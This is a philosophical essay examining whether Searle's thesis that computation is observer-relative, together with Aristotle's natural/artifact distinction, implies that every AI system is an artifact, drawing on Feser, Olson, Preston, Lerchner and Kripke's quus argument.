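# Whether the Observer-Relativity of Computation Shows That Every AI Is an Artifact

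## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The observer-relativity of computation is the thesis that a physical system computes only relative to someone who interprets it. On this view, a pocket calculator has its weight and voltages whether or not anyone is around, but it adds numbers only because people take some of its states to stand for numbers. The American philosopher John Searle defended the thesis from about 1990. Combined with Aristotle's distinction in the *Physics* between natural things and artifacts, the thesis seems to imply that every AI system is an artifact, whatever process produced it.

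AI systems are obviously artifacts in the everyday sense, since companies build them. In the Aristotelian sense, an artifact is natural material that a mind has arranged for an end that is not the material's own, and being made by humans does not by itself make something an artifact. In *Welcome to the machine*, Edward Feser (2014), a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, counts laboratory-made water and new breeds of dog as natural, because what they do flows from what they are. So even if engineers produced a neural network, one can still ask whether it is more like a bed or a new breed of dog. People make confident claims that depend on the answer. A writer in Catholic Insight (2026) takes up Pope Leo's description of AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", and concedes that people rarely give the full reasoning behind such statements.

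One version of the reasoning goes like this:

1. What makes something an AI system is the computation it performs.
2. Nothing physical performs a computation in itself, only relative to an interpreter.
3. What is the kind of thing it is only through minds outside it is an artifact.

Therefore every AI is an artifact, however its weights arose. (The weights are the adjustable numbers that fix how a neural network turns inputs into outputs.)

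Premises 1 and 2 together imply that an AI is an AI only relative to an interpreter, and premise 3 then classifies it as an artifact. This reasoning has a small gap, because it also requires the interpreter to be a mind other than the AI. Searle exempts a conscious person doing sums from the thesis because that person interprets the symbols for himself. An AI that consciously interpreted its own states would presumably be exempt too, so the argument depends on the assumption that no AI does this. The argument does not otherwise bear on whether machines think. Feser (2026) takes the essence of intelligence to be the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Showing whether a machine could have those capacities would require a separate argument.

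The three premises have different sources. Premise 2 is Searle's. As the philosopher Preston summarises the case, computation consists in assigning 0s and 1s, which is always relative to an agent. Saul Kripke and James Ross support the premise separately by claiming that no physical fact settles which function a machine computes. Premise 3 draws on Aristotle and his later followers. Premise 1 is closer to a remark about how people use the term "AI".

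None of the works discussed here puts the three ideas together, though a complete statement of the argument may exist elsewhere. *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (Feser, 2016) supplies one link, that if Searle is right, computation is "a kind of human artifact". But this claim is about computation, and Feser's concern there is whether scientists may use computational notions to explain nature. He also thinks that an Aristotelian, unlike a modern materialist, can answer Searle. *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* (Feser, 2023) comes closest to the whole argument. It lists computers among artifacts and presents two parallel objections to the computer theory of mind, the Aristotelian objection that a human being is a natural substance while a computer is an artifact, and Searle's objection that a mind has meaning of its own while a computer's meaning is derived. Feser does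 not infer one from the other. *Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024) and *The Ontology of AI* (Crespo, 2024) both treat AI as an artifact on Aristotelian grounds, and Tabaczek's stated reason is that engineers supply its ends.

### Natural things, artifacts and heaps

Aristotle begins the second book of the *Physics* by sorting the things that exist. Animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature. Each has within itself a source of motion and rest, where "motion" covers growth and alteration as well as change of place. A bed or a coat has such a source only insofar as it happens to consist of wood or wool, not insofar as it is a bed or a coat. Aristotle borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed.

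The source of change has to belong to the thing because of what the thing is. Aristotle's example is a doctor who cures himself. The cause of the cure is inside the patient, but being a patient is not what makes him skilled in medicine. This qualification matters for machines, many of which have a motor or a battery inside. Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, mentions a wind-up toy, which moves from within only because somebody put the spring there. Cooper nonetheless thinks that advanced AI blurs Aristotle's distinction between artifacts and natural substances, since some systems now act with very little human input and some replicate, and proposes a spectrum between the two. The main example of replication is the xenobot, a tiny robot that researchers assembled from frog cells. This is weak support for a claim about AI, because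 the cells were alive, with their own sources of change, before anyone shaped them, and their reproduction does not depend on a computation running in them.

Modern Aristotelians usually give three marks of the natural, and Feser explains all three with the example of a liana vine. The vine sinks roots, draws up water and climbs towards the forest canopy, and these changes start within it. If Tarzan ties some living vines into a hammock, they go on growing as vines without any help, but they stay in the shape of a hammock only as long as he keeps retying and pruning them.

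Natural objects and artifacts also differ in their kind of form. A substantial form makes a thing the kind of substance it is, and its sign is that the thing has powers beyond the sum of its parts' powers. An accidental form is an arrangement added to substances that already exist. According to Feser, the vine's powers do not reduce to those of its cells and molecules, whereas the hammock's power to hold a sleeping man is only the strength of the vines plus Tarzan's intention to use them that way. By the same test, Feser counts plastic as plausibly natural, although it is made in factories. He denies that a watch is a substance, because its metal parts conduct electricity and bend by their own nature but have no inclination of their own to tell the time.

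The remaining mark is where a thing's ends, or teleology, come from. Taking in water is an end of the vine itself, though the vine doesn't think, whereas the end of napping comes from Tarzan. Feser holds that the marks normally go together, because a thing's form determines its ends and those ends show in how it changes.

Tarzan then forgets about the hammock. The vines die, come untied and drop in a tangle between the trees. On Feser's account, the tangle no longer consists of vines, because it has lost the powers of a vine, and it is no longer a hammock. It is an aggregate, a heap of fibres with no nature of its own and no purpose given to it by a mind. If it happens to hold back water, it works as if it were a dam, but it isn't one because nobody built it to be one. Papandreou (2023) finds a similar place for artifacts, between living beings and heaps, in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. On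 this reading, an artifact is less unified than a living being because its parts are actual things in their own right, but it is more than a heap because it has a form.

The heap is a problem for inferring "artifact" directly from "not a natural substance". Premise 3 avoids this inference by adding a positive condition, dependence on minds. It is less clear whether a thing depends on its interpreter in the same way that the hammock depends on Tarzan, since Tarzan tied the knots and an interpreter need not have touched the thing interpreted.

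### Computation, weights and training

In the usual textbook sense, a computation is a step-by-step transformation of symbols by rules that depend only on which symbols are present and how they are arranged. In column addition, for example, a child who knows the single-digit sums and the rule for carrying can add 478 and 356 without thinking about what numbers are. A program is a list of machine-executable instructions for a computation. A chip is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer has built many tiny switches, often billions. Each switch is at a higher or a lower voltage. Engineers call one of these voltages 1 and the other 0, and they connect the switches so that the voltages change as the rules for the symbols require.

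A neural network is a program that people write only in part. The part they write is short and general. It multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and sends the results to the next layer, which does the same. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights or more. Two networks with the same layout can do entirely different jobs because their weights have different values.

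Training is the procedure that finds those values, and a network with a single weight *w* shows how it works. Suppose the network's output is *w* times the input *x*, and the engineers want it to be double the input. They start with *w* = 0.5 and supply one example, an input of 3 with a target *t* of 6. The network's output is 1.5. They measure the error as (*wx* − *t*)², and the slope of this error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *t*), here −27. The procedure moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, it subtracts 0.01 × (−27) from *w*, which raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.77. The next pass brings it to about 0.99, and after two dozen passes it is within 0.02 of the right value, 2.

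Nobody typed in the 2, though anybody could have. A person could not set billions of weights by hand to fit examples from a large part of the internet. The engineers choose the data, the objective (the measure of error that training reduces), the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting the weights at each step. Training produces weights that, when a chip runs them, continue a sentence or write software by a method that no engineer wrote down and that the engineers may not know.

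### What "the AI" names

There are several candidates for the "something" that is an AI system in Premise 1. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that philosophers have argued at length about whether computers could think but have hardly asked which object would be doing the thinking. Olson's question is about thinkers, but most of the same candidates are also possible answers to the question of what the artifact is.

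An AI could be the hardware, a physical object of metal and silicon. Olson considers this the best answer to the question about thinkers, but admits that it has odd results. The hardware exists before anyone loads the program and survives when someone erases it, so loading an AI would bring no new being into existence. Nor could an AI move to another machine by data transfer, as people tend to suppose. Most people would accept, without hearing about Searle, that the hardware is an artifact. But the same hardware can run a weather forecast in the morning and a chatbot in the afternoon, so it would be an AI only temporarily, if at all.

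It could be the stored weights, which are what people mean when they talk of a company releasing a model or a thief stealing one. Physically, the weights are a pattern of charges in a storage device, and there may be thousands of copies. A file of weights that no machine is running performs no computation, whether or not anyone interprets it, so premise 1 applies to it only loosely.

Another candidate is the running process, the electronic events in the chip as it works through the weights. This best fits the phrase "the computation it performs." Olson objects that events have no mass and are not material things, and that crediting a bundle of events with thinking is like claiming that dances dance. An Aristotelian has a related difficulty, because a process is something that material does, whereas the hammock is material in an arrangement. This difficulty may not be serious, since the Stanford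 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* lists musical performances among the things that philosophers have proposed to count as artifacts.

Last, "the AI" could name the abstract program, which is the same on every machine that runs it. Olson cannot take seriously the idea that such a program thinks. A sequence of instructions exists as soon as somebody thinks of it, even in a world without computers. It also cannot change, and it would have to be both happy and unhappy if it ran on two machines in different moods. It is more plausible that an abstract program is an artifact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes software in its list of artifacts. But premise 2 is about physical things, and an abstract program is not physical.

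The argument would prove nothing if it meant the abstract program in premise 1 and the chip in premise 2. It works best if both premises refer to the hardware *as* running the weights. The silicon then corresponds to the vines, and computing to the hammock. Some philosophers would add that when the hardware runs the weights, a new object comes into being, made from the same matter as the computer but distinct from it, as a statue is distinct from its lump of clay. Olson rejects that view for thinkers because it would make the computer a mindless physical duplicate of the thinking thing. Feser's Aristotelian would not accept it either, since on that account tying a hammock only modifies the vines.

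### Why training raises the question

Aristotle held that things made by craft originate in the craftsman or, more exactly, in the form of the thing in the maker's mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A carpenter has the bed in mind before making it, and a programmer who writes a routine for sorting names has the algorithm in mind in much the same way. But nobody has a trained network's algorithm in mind before training produces it.

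Under the standard modern definition, an artifact is an object that someone intentionally produced, for a purpose, by modifying materials. This excludes unintended by-products such as the shavings from a woodcarving. A trained network as a whole easily meets the definition. The particular algorithm in its weights is harder to classify, because the engineers wanted something that would do the job and had no view about how. The encyclopedia discusses a similar borderline case, a path that people have worn between the kitchen and the vegetable garden without meaning to make one. A deliberately trodden path could match it exactly, and it seems strange to call only one of them an artifact. Training also works through a vast number of small effects that nobody directs individually, though somebody did start the process to get a result.

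Aristotle writes that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce the same results by nature. Someone impressed by training might think that it puts at least some of the art into the material, which would count against calling every AI an artifact. Tabaczek considers whether new dispositions emerging in AI systems might amount to a rudimentary teleology of their own, and replies that they remain accidental to the system because they derive from ends that engineers introduced and still depend on them. That can't be the full answer, since dog breeders also choose what they select for, and Feser is content to call the resulting dogs natural. The better reply is that the breeder starts with animals that already have ends, whereas the engineer starts with silicon, which has none that bear on language or arithmetic. But this reply concerns only the starting material, so it doesn't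 address the claim that training adds something.

The numbered argument does not depend on settling the dispute. Training is a physical process that leaves a machine in a physical state. If no physical state amounts to a computation in itself, then no history of adjustments, no matter how long or how little guided, can produce one that does. Premise 2 alone therefore supports the conclusion's last clause, "however its weights arose".

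## Searle: syntax is not intrinsic to physics

Premise 2, that nothing physical performs a computation in itself, comes from Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Searle separated three questions. On the first two, he said that a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, and that the mind is not a program, for reasons he had given ten years earlier. The third was whether the brain itself is a digital computer. He called the view that it is "cognitivism" and used the lecture to attack it. The text became chapter 9 of his *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), with few changes and some useful additions. He considered ordinary computers the easy case because they have users, and he discussed them mainly to show what a brain would lack.

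### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle found so little agreement about what computation is that he went back to the mathematician Alan Turing's definition. Turing's imaginary machine can change a 0 on its tape to a 1, change a 1 to a 0, or move the tape one square left or right, according to its program. A home computer contains things that we can treat as 0s and 1s, but no tape and no actual 0s or 1s. Almost anything can be treated this way. The philosopher Ned Block described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested that a group of pigeons could be trained to peck as a Turing machine. Cognitivists were delighted by such examples because they seemed to show that a mind depends on its program and not on brain tissue, but Searle thought the examples should worry them.

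If a computer is anything to which someone could assign 0s and 1s, then everything is a computer. Searle's example is the wall behind him, which on this definition is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. One way to get this result is to pair the states that WordStar passes through in a session with the same number of successive states of the wall. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. The brain would then be a computer, but this would not help us understand it, since the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas would be computers too. Hilary Putnam had already turned a similar idea into a theorem.

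The pairing is weak because it covers only what actually happened. If the typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, but nothing in the pairing guarantees that the wall would have changed to match. Searle accepted in 1990 that a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. By 1992 he did not think the problem was serious, and he added that a computer needs enough causal structure to settle what it would have done in other circumstances. The philosopher Ronald Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, passes on an anonymous referee's related suggestion that the wall may have the "implementational capacity" for many programs, because its states match theirs, but that a system implements a program only if the stored program interacts causally with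 the rest of the device. So the wall is a poor reason for believing premise 2, and Searle did not rest his case on it.

### Why a tighter definition does not help

Searle thought the problem with the wall arose from a deeper one, that "syntax" does not name a physical feature the way "mass" does. Syntax is about which symbol is which and how symbols may combine, regardless of what they mean.

Searle explains the problem by comparing computers with carburettors and thermostats. Manufacturers can make a carburettor from brass or steel, but it has to mix fuel with air, and this rules out most materials. "Nobody says you can make carburetors out of pigeons", he remarks. There is no corresponding physical effect that every computer has to produce. A computer only needs states that can be labelled 0 and 1 and that follow one another in the right order, and pigeons can meet that requirement. The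 variety of possible computers is therefore not as harmless as a cognitivist might expect.

*Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998), in a reply to Searle, describes an example of Block's that makes the role of the labels easier to see. A device has two inputs and an output, each at either 4 or 7 volts. The output is at 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and at 7 otherwise. Block counts 4 volts as 1 and 7 volts as 0, so the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Swapping the labels makes the same device an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

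| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 4 V as 1, 7 V as 0 | 4 V as 0, 7 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 4 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 4, 7 | 7 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7, 4 | 7 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 7, 7 | 7 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Searle mentions Block's voltages only to point out that Block calls the assignment conventional. But the swap shows why Searle could give up the wall example and keep his conclusion. Unlike the wall, the gate has the causal structure that a stricter definition would require. Its inputs cause its output, and different inputs would have caused a different output, but no measurement would show that 4 volts is a 1 rather than a 0.

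Searle closes the address with a summary in eight steps, which in shortened form are:

1. The textbook definition of computation is syntactic: computation is the manipulation of symbols.
2. Physics does not define symbols. Every actual symbol is a physical thing, but no physical feature makes two things the same symbol.
3. So people do not discover computation in the physics. They assign it.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is a digital computer in itself.
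5. Some physical systems suit computational use better than others, which is why people build and program them. The interpretation comes from those people.
6. When people explain what a machine did by its program, they cite no causes beyond the physics of the machine and the intentions of its users and programmers.
7. Cognitive scientists usually escape the conclusion by tacitly assuming a homunculus, a little interpreter inside the brain.
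8. It is no escape to call the brain an information processor, because in itself it contains only neurobiological processes, some of which cause consciousness.

Searle's wall example does not appear here, although he remarks in the original step 4 that one can assign a computational interpretation to anything. Only steps 1 to 4 matter for premise 2.

The two versions of step 4 differ slightly. In 1990 Searle held that "the brain is a digital computer" is not even false, because it has no clear sense. In 1992 he gave it two clear senses. It is trivially true if it means that someone could interpret the brain as computing, and trivially false if it means that brain processes are computational in themselves. He thought nothing is computational in itself except a conscious agent intentionally working through a computation. Premise 2 generalises the second answer and keeps this exception.

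### From step 2 to step 3

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 2 to step 3, which an opponent can try to block by describing computers without symbols. On this view, a computer is a system with distinct physical states that follow one another in a certain pattern, and "0" and "1" are shorthand for those states. Searle anticipates this and replies that a physical state is a computational state only relative to someone who assigns it a computational role, but this reply comes close to repeating his conclusion.

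Searle compares computations to chairs. People might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but those objects would not be functioning as chairs unless someone used them or regarded them as chairs. Searle grants that scientists might similarly find a pattern of events in his brain that exactly matches the running of vi, a text editor on his computer. In his view, that pattern would not be functioning as a computation unless someone interpreted it as one.

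Searle allows that the pattern can exist without an observer, and he has no reason to deny that the causal structure behind it can too. The remaining dispute is whether a system with the right pattern and causal structure is already computing, or is merely suitable for someone to compute with. Premise 2 is true if "computing" is a word like "chair", and false if it is a word like "pumping". Searle himself used pumping as an example of a plain fact about the heart, before he took the view that functions are observer-relative as well. The comparison with chairs clarifies Searle's position, but it does not show which kind of word "computing" is.

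The argument is easy to confuse with Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a program for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces suitable answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for meaning, but he still assumed that a computer has a syntax. He withdrew that assumption in 1990, remarking that he should have seen the point ten years earlier. According to Preston, the Chinese Room, if it succeeds, shows that computation is not sufficient for cognition, while the later argument is meant to show that it is not necessary either. Only the later argument supports premise 2, because a machine that manipulated symbols in its own right without understanding them would illustrate the Chinese Room's conclusion but be a counterexample to premise 2.

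### What "intrinsic" has to mean

In 1992 Searle added a test for telling intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. If there had never been any observers or users, there would still be mountains, molecules and gravitational attraction, but no bathtubs, chairs or nice days for a picnic. He did not mean that observer-relative features are arbitrary, since some objects are much better to sit on than others.

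As stated, the test wrongly classifies beliefs and desires as observer-relative. *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* points out that they would also disappear if all observers did, yet Searle counts them as intrinsic. The paper treats this as a technical difficulty. A fairly natural repair is to call a feature observer-relative if a thing has it only because someone treats or interprets the thing in a certain way. A person's belief is then not observer-relative, because it requires that person to exist but does not require anyone to regard the person as having it.

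A more serious complaint comes from Endicott, who finds an "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for "intrinsic" in Searle's book. Endicott counts three:

- **Determined by physics.** The lower-level physical facts settle whether a system has the feature.
- **Definable in physical terms.** One can say what the feature is using only the vocabulary of physics.
- **Real.** The system actually has the feature, as opposed to having it "as if", derivatively or relative to an observer.

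Premise 2 has to deny that computation is intrinsic in the sense of "real". The argument about AI classifies things by their dependence on minds, so it needs the claim that without an interpreter there would be no computation. Step 2 of Searle's summary establishes only the weaker claim that "symbol" cannot be defined in physical terms. The same is true of "predator". Lions, spiders and pitcher plants probably share no physical feature that everything else lacks, yet a lion is a predator whatever anyone thinks about it. Preston makes this objection with the organs of the body, whose biological functions may not reduce to physics but do not depend on anyone treating the organs in a special way. White makes it with an ice cube in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*. Physicists choose the large-scale quantities, such as entropy, that they use to explain melting, and a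 complete description of the particles would not settle which quantities to use. But the ice melts whether or not anyone makes that choice, so having to choose a vocabulary for a process does not by itself make the process depend on an observer.

The claim that physics does not determine syntax might better support premise 2. If the physical facts leave open which symbols a system contains, an interpreter is the obvious candidate to settle the matter. But the relevant facts can include more than the system's present state. Two hollows in the sand can have exactly the same shape although only one is a footprint, and the sand's history determines which one, without any interpreter. To support premise 2, the computation would have to remain open even given the system's history and surroundings. Searle asserts something like this more than he argues for it, and the arguments of Kripke and Ross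 are a more direct attempt to show it.

Block's gate gives Searle some support, because its voltages fit AND and OR equally well. Someone who thinks computation is real can answer that there is one pattern of voltages with two labels, just as 0 °C and 32 °F are two labels for one temperature. That seems right about the pattern, but AND and OR are different functions, whereas the two temperature readings agree. So on this answer, it may not be a fact about the gate that it computes AND.

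The DNA in cells may be a case of syntax without any observer. Each triplet of bases that codes for an amino acid specifies a particular one, and White notes that nothing about the triplet itself requires that pairing. The pairing is arbitrary, much as it is arbitrary that 4 volts counts as a 1, but once it was established there were good biological reasons for it to persist. Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, rebuts Searle by using the relation between triplets and amino acids as a model of how syntactic properties can be high-level features of physical interactions that are not themselves syntactic. A defender of Searle could insist that this is only chemistry, which biologists find convenient to describe as a code, but cells responded to triplets in these regular ways long before there were biologists. The example shows that an arbitrary pairing need not be anyone's decision, though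 I would not call it decisive, since it leaves open whether a chip resembles a cell in the relevant way.

### Preston's version: someone must have assigned the digits

Preston thinks that Searle has found something important but that "observer-relativity" is a misleading name for it. On Preston's account, whether a calculator calculates depends on its designers having once assigned binary digits to its electronic states, not on anyone looking at it or having an opinion about it. Similarly, whether a piece of paper is currency has an objective answer, but that answer depends on what someone at a central bank did in the past.

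Endicott objected that treating a state as a 0 might simply be correct, just as it is correct to treat the adults at a conference as adults. Preston replies that either consistent assignment of digits to voltages would work equally well, so there is no fact about which digit a voltage represents until someone chooses an assignment.

This version is easier to believe than Searle's. A calculator left running after the last human had died would still be computing, because its designers had made the assignment. This version also suits the larger argument better. The earlier worry was that someone could interpret a thing without having touched it, unlike Tarzan with his hammock. A designer, however, has built the device around the assignment. The same is true of the chips that run a trained network, since their designers settled what would count as a 0 and a 1 before training began.

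But part of Preston's case is that without an assignment, people could not understand the device's activity, or recognise or use it as computation. This concerns what people could know or do, and it does not follow that no computation would be taking place. Preston also allows that there may be good reason to extend the concept of computation to natural systems, provided that nobody presents the extension as a discovery.

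### Homunculi and causal powers

The remaining steps of the summary deal with attempts to attribute computation to the brain without assuming a user. Searle's main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system starts from a two-dimensional array on the retina and ends with a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asks who reads this description. If a homunculus does, the theory has explained the mind by assuming another mind inside it.

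The standard reply, which Searle credits to Daniel Dennett, is to replace the clever homunculus with stupider ones. A machine may multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and it may add by converting the numbers to binary and applying a simple procedure to the digits. At the lowest level there are only switches that flip between 0 and 1, which takes no intelligence. Searle answers that this gets rid of the intelligence but not the interpreter, because a flip is only a change of voltage until someone counts it as a change from 0 to 1. The users of an ordinary computer do this, but a brain has no users, and he thinks it no more computes shape from shading than a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

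Endicott objects that Searle misdescribes his opponents as holding that only the bottom level is real. The usual view is that multiplication is as real as the switching it depends on. As for premise 2, the homunculus charge works only against someone who already agrees that symbols need a reader. If a state can be a symbol because of what it does in a mechanism, it needs no reader. So the charge may block a reply by people who accept step 3, but it gives no additional reason to accept that step.

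A similar point applies to the claim that programs have no causal powers. According to Searle, the 0s and 1s cause nothing because they exist only relative to an observer, and the electronics causes everything the machine does. He admits it is then puzzling that people explain events by programs, as when they say that pressing a key has a certain result because the machine is running the text editor vi rather than emacs. He answers that such an explanation does no more than indicate that some physical cause is producing a familiar pattern, which is enough for making predictions, and refer indirectly to the people who programmed the machine. He compares it to explaining why a book opens with a passage about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. The reference to programmers explains less for a trained network, because no programmer wrote its method.

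As Endicott observes, the claim about causal powers and Searle's denial that the brain processes information both depend on the claim that syntax is observer-relative. Neither can therefore be used to support that claim. In any case, a lack of extra causal powers would be a poor sign of observer-relativity. *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* notes that Searle also denies that large-scale physical properties have causal powers distinct from those of the underlying microphysical properties. Liquidity is one of his examples, and nobody concludes that water is liquid only relative to an observer.

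### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, restates the case with present-day AI in view. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though a disclaimer describes the conclusions as the author's own. The starting point is the standard picture of implementation:

```
A  ---- rules of the program ---->  A′
^                                   ^
| f                                 | f
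|                                   |
p  ------- laws of physics ------>  p′
```

Here *p* and *p′* are successive physical states of a machine, *A* and *A′* are successive states of an abstract computation, and *f* is a mapping from the physical states to the abstract ones. The machine implements the computation if *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. For example, after someone enters 2 + 3 on a calculator, one can wait for the voltages to change and then read off the result, or read off the problem and add the numbers. If the calculator works, both methods give 5.

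Most discussions of the picture are about which mappings to allow. Lerchner instead asks where *A* and *f* are, and answers that neither is in the machine, because the abstract states are concepts, which only a creature with experiences can form. For instance, it forms the concept of red by encountering many red things and keeping only what they have in common. The mapping is an association in such a creature's mind between its concepts and some physical tokens. Lerchner calls the creature a "mapmaker" because "observer" suggests somebody looking passively at a map that already exists.

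Lerchner defends this by distinguishing discretization from alphabetization, which people tend to confuse. A transistor may settle at 5 volts and stay there despite small disturbances. This is discretization, and it is a physical fact about the circuit. Alphabetization assigns such stable states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, and only a mapmaker can do it. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker assigns both voltages to the same symbol.

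On this account, neural networks are no exception. A computer stores a network's internal states as floating-point numbers, which have a finite number of possible values, and each value is a symbol, even though people often describe the states as continuous. An analog chip would not avoid the problem, because somebody would still have to identify certain physical states as the readout. Lerchner also claims that the same sequence of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of stock prices, depending on the mapping.

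The distinction between discretization and alphabetization is useful, but I think Lerchner attributes too much to the mapmaker. In an ordinary digital circuit, later components respond in nearly the same way to slightly different voltages, because engineers designed them to. The grouping of voltages into two kinds is therefore partly a fact about how the circuit behaves. But the circuit does not determine which kind is called 1, or what a 1 stands for.

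Lerchner's claim is also weaker than Searle's, and premise 2 needs the stronger one. Lerchner's abstract states are meaningful concepts, so it is no surprise they require a mind, whereas Searle claims that even a meaningless symbol requires an observer. Someone could agree with Lerchner that nothing in a chip means anything by itself and still hold that the chip manipulates meaningless symbols in its own right. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who are sympathetic to Lerchner and trace the argument back through Searle, do make the further point in *From Maps to Metabolism* that physical facts alone do not settle how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundaries.

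Lerchner's argument is about machine consciousness, not whether AI is an artifact. Lerchner opposes computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware. Lerchner reasons that if computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker, it cannot be what produces consciousness. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, and Lerchner thinks that simulating a brain likewise produces no experience. The paper calls advanced AI a "non-sentient tool", which may sound Aristotelian, but it emphasizes "non-sentient" and offers no theory of what makes something a tool.

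Lerchner also allows that an artificial system, even a non-living one, might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, though its program would not be the reason. Bishop and Nasuto point out that Searle left the same possibility open in 1980 for machines with causal powers equivalent to those of brains. Premise 2 might not apply to such a system, just as it does not apply to a person doing sums.

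## Kripke and Ross: no physical fact settles which function a machine computes

Premise 2 requires more than Searle's point that physics does not define symbols. Saul Kripke and James Ross argued for formal indeterminacy, the stronger claim that physical facts do not determine which of several incompatible functions a system realizes. A function here is a mathematical rule that pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 2 and 3 with 5.

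### Quus

Kripke introduced his example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because this person has always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

```
x quus y  =  x + y   if x and y are both less than 57
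          =  5       otherwise
```

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has some limit they have never passed, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from addition only beyond that limit. The person can't settle the matter by replying "but I always said plus", or by remembering the thought "I mean plus, not quus", because the sceptic can ask what those words meant. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the person meant.

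Kripke's application of this to machines is less well known. He put it in a long footnote in the book and developed it in unpublished lectures in 1984. Jeff Buechner reported it in detail in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), using a transcript and tape recordings, and Burgess did so in *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016), using a transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in Austria. Buechner has since explained that, apart from direct quotations, the 2011 chapter does not separate Kripke's points from Buechner's own. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a program and that the same mental states could occur in very different materials.

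### Malfunction depends on the program

An abstract program for addition gives the right answer for any two numbers, however large, but a physical machine has limited memory and parts that wear out, so it eventually gives a wrong answer or stops. Its actual outputs therefore match addition only for a limited set of inputs, and they match countless other functions equally well.

Kripke objects that we can't establish that a machine computes addition by saying it would always give the sum if it never malfunctioned, because what counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is the question at issue. If a calculator is running a program for quus, then 5 is the correct response to 68 and 57, and 125 would be a sign of a malfunction.

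Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture and explains it in terms of grammar. "Is malfunctioning" looks like "is hot", which describes an object by itself, but it is short for "is malfunctioning *as an implementation of*" some program. Once somebody specifies the program, an engineer can examine the machine to find out whether it is malfunctioning, but nothing in the machine specifies the program. Buechner describes the result as a circle, in which people can idealize a machine's behaviour only if they already know which function it computes, and can know which function it computes only by idealizing its behaviour.

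Physical damage does not settle which function a machine computes, because whether the damage counts as a malfunction depends on the program. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that a machine with a stuck gear could be working correctly relative to some eccentric program, under which a freely turning gear would be the fault. A commenter on Feser's post gave the example of a fuse, which is designed to blow.

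### An adder that returns 44

An 8-bit adder is a simple circuit that shows the problem without any strange functions. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255, each written as eight binary digits, and returns a result of eight binary digits. Suppose that someone enters 200 and 100:

```
    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0     200
+   0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0     100
  1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0     300   (nine digits)
    0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0      44   (the eight digits that come out)
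```

The true sum has nine binary digits, but the circuit has only eight output lines, so it loses the leading 1, which is worth 256, and returns 44. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the adder is supposed to do.

| Rule the adder is supposed to follow | Correct result for 200 and 100 | Verdict on 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 300 | Wrong |
| Addition modulo 256 | 44 | Correct |
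| Saturating addition | 255 | Wrong |

Engineers deliberately use both addition modulo 256, which works like a clock with 256 hours where 0 follows 255, and saturating addition, which stops at the largest number available.

The adder accepts 65,536 pairs of numbers. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 agree on 32,896 of them and disagree on the rest. Someone could test every pair and still not learn whether the circuit was failing at ordinary addition about half the time or succeeding at modular addition all the time. The problem is therefore not a shortage of data, as it may seem to be with quus, which differs from addition only on inputs nobody has tried yet.

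Many processors also produce a one-bit signal, called a carry flag, when the ninth digit is 1. A programmer can treat the flag as an error report or, when adding large numbers in eight-digit pieces, as an ordinary carry from one piece to the next. The flag therefore has the same ambiguity as the output.

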